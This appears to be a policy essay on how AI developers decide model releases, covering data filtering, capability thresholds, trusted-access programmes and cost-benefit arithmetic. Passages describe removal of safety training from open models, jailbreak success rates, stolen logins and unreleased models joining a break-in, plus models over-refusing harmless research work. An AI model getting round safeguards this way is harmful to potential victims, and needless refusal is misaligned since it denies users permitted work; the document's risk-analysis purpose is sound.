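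The hacking results soon became outdated. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's practice networks without hints, mostly because they managed their time badly, misused tools or gave up too early. These are general weaknesses of agents, and extra training on hacking did little to correct them. Later models improved in these areas, and by April 2026 one of them could complete AISI's 32-step attack. An open-weight model with the same improvements would be much more dangerous even if nobody had trained it to hack.

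A more basic objection to justifying releases by their marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose ten companies each publish a model that scores two points higher than the best open-weight model before it. Each company can truthfully say that it has added only two points, but together they have added 20. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so in its first question, by comparing the model with a fixed threshold. A company that asked only the second question, about marginal risk, could approve every step towards a very dangerous model.

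### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to limit what a model knows instead of which questions it will answer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch. Their strictest filter excluded any document with two or more terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

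The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One existing method, which scrambles how a trained model processes dangerous subjects, failed even after retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

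This is the most promising result so far for open-weight models, because a user can't restore knowledge just by removing refusals. But 10,000 steps is not a high barrier, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than the computing time. The collection that included their biological texts and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

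Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would add little, because the person could search directly. That may be true of specialists, but the novices in the 2026 study of written biology tasks did badly with the internet alone. A model that finds a paper and explains it could help them considerably. Scrambling a model's processing made it harder for the model to use supplied information, so this method and filtering work better together. No combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

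The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests covered related scientific knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and halved the weight of several biological datasets in training. Wallace and colleagues then found that the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had similar general performance and was trained without reducing those datasets. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because reducing a subject's share of the training data is much milder than removing every document that mentions it. It is still unclear how much data a company would have to remove when training a large model, and how much useful knowledge of biology the model would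 lose.

Filtering is better suited to biological weapons than to phishing or hacking because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in relatively few documents. Spear phishing requires only ordinary writing ability, which no company could remove from a chatbot. Hacking depends heavily on programming and on general persistence in using tools, which are among the main reasons people pay for these models.

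## Deciding who gets access as models improve

A company with a new model has to decide who may use it and what it should refuse. People who want weak models to refuse very little usually rely on three premises.

1. A weak model adds little to what people can already do with the internet, existing tools and other available models.
2. Refusals burden honest users, who make up nearly all of a chatbot's users.
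3. Stricter rules can wait until models are strong enough to be dangerous.

They conclude that a company should release a weak model with few restrictions and save its safeguards for later ones.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the baseline. A company should compare its model with those downloads to learn how much difference its own release would make. A government that wants to know whether chatbots in general have made people more dangerous should compare people who use chatbots with people who have only the internet.

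### How the premises fare for each harm

Small models help with phishing much more than a search engine does, but one additional permissive chatbot adds almost nothing because comparable models are already free. Refusals would block much ordinary office correspondence, and they would work no better on a stronger model because its phishing emails would look even more legitimate. The conclusion therefore holds for phishing, even though weak models can do harm.

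For hacking, the first premise was reasonable for the chatbots of 2025, which gave novices modest help. It fails for early 2026 models working as agents, which solved all of RAND's challenges. The second premise has good support. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the leading models have often refused to help many security professionals who were trying to protect systems. The third premise is the weakest, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones. If companies wait to act until a permissive model does serious damage, people may already have downloaded others like it.

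In biology, the evidence for the first premise is strongest for novices doing laboratory work, who did not clearly benefit from 2025 models. It is weaker for novices answering written questions and for trained biologists, both of whom gained more. The second premise is true of broad refusals but less so of narrow ones. Google, for example, blocked many more dangerous prompts while still answering almost all harmless ones. Waiting is riskiest in biology because nobody can undo an outbreak, and an outbreak might be the first clear proof that a model had become dangerous.

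### Objections to waiting

One objection to comparing each model with those already available is that the baseline rises with every release, so no single release ever looks risky. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem with gpt-oss. A company can reply that it controls only the small risk its own model adds, since holding that model back would not remove the others. That is true of its own users, but its release also becomes part of the next company's baseline and makes the next release easier to justify. A fixed comparison, such as what people could do with the internet alone in 2023, would show the total increase across releases.

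A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people build better tools for it or train it further. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 chapter by an American government agency, gives the example of Evo, a model of DNA. Less than a month after its release, others had retrained it on data about a group of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are harmless and useful in medicine, but the case shows that developers have little control over what others train a published model on.

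The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that companies leave a margin of safety between the risk they measure and the risk they are willing to accept, with a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. This works well for moderate improvements but less well for open weights, because people can keep improving the model for years and the company would have to guess in advance how capable it will become.

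Tests also go out of date. Suppose the best models can reliably complete hacking tasks of a certain length, and some dangerous attack is M times as long. If the length they can manage doubles every d months, the finding that no model can carry out the attack will last about

months = d × log₂(M)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would be able to manage attacks four times as long as they can now in a little over nine months, and eight times as long in about 14. The formula describes the best models at any time, whereas a particular model improves only as its tools do. A company can therefore trust a test of its own model for longer than a claim about what AI can't do. It could also put an expiry date on each decision and test again before then.

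The last objection is that customers build products around a permissive model, and those products may fail when the company tightens its rules. Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless protein-design tasks than the model before it, so a laboratory that had built its software on the older model could have been unable to do much of its work after upgrading. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. When the safeguards flag an action, ChatGPT users may get a chance to review it, but in software that customers have built on the model, the task just stops.

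Companies do tighten their rules despite such drawbacks, so permissive rules are hard but not impossible to reverse. Companies could make tightening easier by announcing from the start which abilities they may later restrict and by offering vetted users another way to get them, though none of this helps once a model's weights are public.

### How capability thresholds work

Developers use capability thresholds to decide in advance when to add safeguards. A company describes a level of dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it.

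| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, for hacking | Remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February |
| OpenAI's Critical, for hacking | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at this level in September |
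| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic has safeguards against such help on its strongest models |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Significantly help attackers to make novel weapons that could do far more damage | Anthropic judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 was below it, but with less confidence than for earlier models |

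Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release them. The risk from unreleased models became less theoretical in the summer of 2026, when two models OpenAI was still testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

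Astra shows how the process works. In August, after early tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the results. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

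This is strong evidence, but it doesn't quite match OpenAI's own definition, which refers to many well-protected systems, because OpenAI acted on detailed results from only a few. AISI's Zero Energy test, published three months later, supports OpenAI's decision, because Astra took over a hardened network without human guidance.

Anthropic's thresholds rely more on human judgement. Its evidence includes experts' ratings of the models and trials with biologists. No trial can test CB-2 directly, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a novel weapon, so the company has to infer from safer tasks how much help a model would give.

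Developers act before anyone has proved uplift because proof can take longer than a model stays new, as it did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The costs of the two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost to honest users. Safeguards are worth having when

p × H > C

If restrictions on access would cost honest users $1 million and could prevent $100 million of harm (invented numbers), a chance of danger above 1% is enough to justify them. Researchers using a conventional statistical test need far stronger evidence than that to call an effect real.

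But a company could say "cannot rule out" of almost any new model, and a reputation for dangerous models can be good publicity. The inequality is useful only if someone tries to estimate p and C, and OpenAI published no estimate of either with its decision on Astra. The discovery of new flaws in real software is more persuasive than the formula would be with guessed numbers.

### From a test result to a decision

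Most companies don't say how large an effect must be before they act on it. Gupta and colleagues set a rule for this in advance in their 527-participant study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. The experts who scored the plans didn't know which ones were written with a model's help.

Under the rule, a model's help is material if it improves at least one of the scores by a statistically significant amount, after correction for the number of comparisons, and by at least 10% of the scale (one point on a ten-point scale, or 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success). Both conditions must hold for plans that people wrote with the model from the start and for plans that they revised with it.

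The researchers also checked whether at least 10% of the work done with the model contained instruction as good as an expert's, whether the answers included any practical technical instructions, and whether the plans seemed more likely to succeed than past attempts at such attacks.

| Field | Material help | Share with expert-level instruction | Estimated success above the historical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
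| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

Only the radiological result crossed every threshold. The developers responded by training the model on examples of the requests it should have handled more safely and updating the system that screens its conversations. When they repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. According to Gupta and colleagues, all of this happened before the model's wider release.

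A rule like this makes it harder for a company to explain away a result it dislikes. But the expert-level test was of little use, because the model passed it easily in all four fields, including the three where it gave no material help. A chatbot can explain things as well as a specialist without helping people write better plans than they could with a search engine.

The 10% requirement is more worrying. If experts raised their estimate of an attack's chance of success from 1% to 9%, the increase would be too small to count, even though the attack would be nine times as likely to work. For an attack that could kill hundreds of people, 8 percentage points is an enormous increase. The rule could also miss a model that greatly helps people to write plans but not to revise them. Both features protect the developer against false alarms. The correction for multiple comparisons does too, but it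 also makes real effects harder to detect.

The retest showed only that the new safeguards stopped people with little training from getting much help. The study excluded more skilled users, who might get around the safeguards. Someone with the model's weights might also be able to restore the help it originally gave. Gupta and colleagues expect that developers will have to reset the thresholds as models improve.

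### The options for release

Once a company has its test results, it can choose among several kinds of release or combine them.

| Option | Can the company reverse it? | Can the company see misuse? | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No | Not on private copies | Lowest, and users can adapt the model |
| Public chatbot | Yes, for future use | Yes | Low |
| Public chatbot with narrow blocks | Yes, and it can adjust each block | Yes, including blocked attempts | Some lost work close to dangerous subjects |
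| Trusted access | Yes, one user at a time | Yes, and it knows who the users are | High for anyone who is waiting or doesn't qualify |
| No release | It can release the model later | Only among its own staff | Highest, since nobody outside benefits |

A company can withdraw access to a model, but it can't take back what users have already learned from it. This matters most in biology, where one good answer may be useful for years, and least in phishing, where the model helps by producing a steady supply of messages.

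Anthropic chose trusted access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which gave selected organisations a head start on attackers. The head start was short because within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the same 32-step attack, and by June Anthropic had a successor, Claude Mythos 5. A few weeks is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but not a hospital's old machines.

OpenAI combined several options for Astra. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some security customers got the model first, in early September, with other paying customers to follow. People on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan did not get access. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

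For everyone else, the arrangement depends on refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures may draw attention to an account, which is why OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

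#### Trusted access in practice

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. Its purpose, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), is to get strong models to defenders before attackers use such models on a large scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes the programme's two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue can use general models to find flaws, review code, analyse malicious software and respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red also covers offensive work, such as attacking a client's systems with permission to test their defences.

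In November OpenAI added a stronger model for the second group. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a system for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, OpenAI rated the model Critical and gave it first to some Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow within weeks. The company says the model found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

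These results are impressive for defenders, if OpenAI's figures are right. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. But a flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it, and the reports differ on how many of the repairs were complete. The Vanguard USA says the owners had patched all the flaws. UA.News says Mozilla had begun to issue fixes for Firefox and OpenAI had sent the Linux developers details of 304 critical findings with proposed repairs.

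Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. They have a point, because the limits may stop a defender's model halfway through a job, while an attacker's model has no such limits, though it may be several months behind. The complaint supports faster vetting and wider membership more than public release, which would give attackers the better model too.

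Vetting has its own weaknesses. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle to prove their identity, which a large security company can do easily. Criminals can also steal a trusted user's login, as the French-speaking activist stole logins to ordinary Claude accounts. OpenAI has added identity and account-security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber. These should help, but they make it harder for small organisations to join.

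### From monitoring open models to releasing them in tiers

In July 2024 the US government decided against restricting the open-weight models then available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks instead and announced the policy in a fact sheet (NTIA, 2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out a plan for the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. The agency thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

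NTIA wrote at the time that no model offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that in the near term open weights might help cyberattackers most with phishing. It was probably right about phishing but too confident about weapons, because the trials of that period were too small to rule out a moderate gain.

The recommendation was sensible for the models of 2024, but by the time monitoring gives the government evidence about a model, people have already downloaded it, so a restriction can apply only to the next one. NTIA noted that somebody had removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. Keeping the option to restrict models is therefore much more useful if the government can test them before release.

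*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025; recirculated February 2026) proposes tiers of access instead. Most models could remain open. If a model crosses a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, as medical databases do with patient data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a closed environment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

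Restricted downloads are the least convincing part of the proposal. They work for medical data partly because a leak usually harms a limited number of patients and few people want to steal the files. But one leaked copy of a powerful model would give everyone permanent access. A closed environment is safer, though it may be too limiting for researchers who want to study or change the model's inner workings.

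Companies' different standards are another difficulty. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with warnings about weapons risks, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure the risks Anthropic was worried about, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, a tiered system that only some companies follow would mostly move users to the other companies.

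There are still few binding rules. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report in January 2025, and that July Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

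The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a simpler kind of staged release that a single company could adopt without waiting for a common standard. The company would host the model first, learn how people use and misuse it, and consider publishing the weights later. The benefit depends on how far the model is ahead of free alternatives.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has a permissive model that is good at programming and security work. It can host the model, publish the weights, or, more cautiously, host a version with narrow blocks. The numbers in this example are invented.

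- Compared with the cautious version, honest users gain $1 million a month from a permissive hosted model and $1.5 million a month from open weights.
- A permissive model that is no better than the free alternatives adds $0.1 million of harm a month, mainly because some attackers find it convenient.
- A model four months ahead of the free alternatives has a 10% chance of letting unskilled attackers do what they couldn't do before, at a cost to victims of $40 million a month. Otherwise it too adds $0.1 million a month.
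- If a hosted model proves dangerous, the company notices after one month and switches to the cautious version. It can't do this with published weights.
- After four months the free alternatives catch up, and the comparison ends.

If the stronger model has open weights, the expected harm over four months is 90% of $0.4 million plus 10% of $160 million, or about $16.4 million. If the same model stays on the company's servers, the bad outcome lasts only one month, so the $160 million falls to $40 million and the total expected harm is about $4.4 million.

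| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected added harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as free alternatives, hosted | $4.0 million | $0.4 million | +$3.6 million |
| Same level as free alternatives, open weights | $6.0 million | $0.4 million | +$5.6 million |
| Four months ahead, hosted | $3.7 million | $4.4 million | −$0.7 million |
| Four months ahead, open weights | $6.0 million | $16.4 million | −$10.4 million |

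Given these numbers, the company should publish the weaker model and put narrow blocks on the stronger one. The argument for permissive release depends on the model being no better than what people can get for free, so it fails for a model that is only four months ahead.

Small adjustments would change the result in the third row. If the company noticed misuse after two weeks instead of a month, hosting the stronger model without blocks would come out about $1.3 million ahead. Hosting it without blocks also becomes worthwhile if the chance of serious danger is below about 8%, compared with about 3.5% for open weights. A company that monitors its users well can therefore justify more permissive access to the same model than one that doesn't.

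The result is much less favourable for biology. A one-in-1,000 chance that a permissive model contributes to an outbreak costing $100 billion adds $100 million of expected harm, many times the benefit in any row of the table. Monitoring would also help less, because an attacker could get the necessary information in the first week and do nothing visible for months. Narrow blocks on the most dangerous biological questions are worthwhile even on a model with only a small lead, unless free alternatives already give the same answers.

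The example also leaves out the rising baseline. It stops counting losses after four months, when other companies' free models can do the same things. Attackers keep using those models and victims keep losing money, but these later losses count as part of the baseline. The next company to run this calculation will start from that higher baseline.
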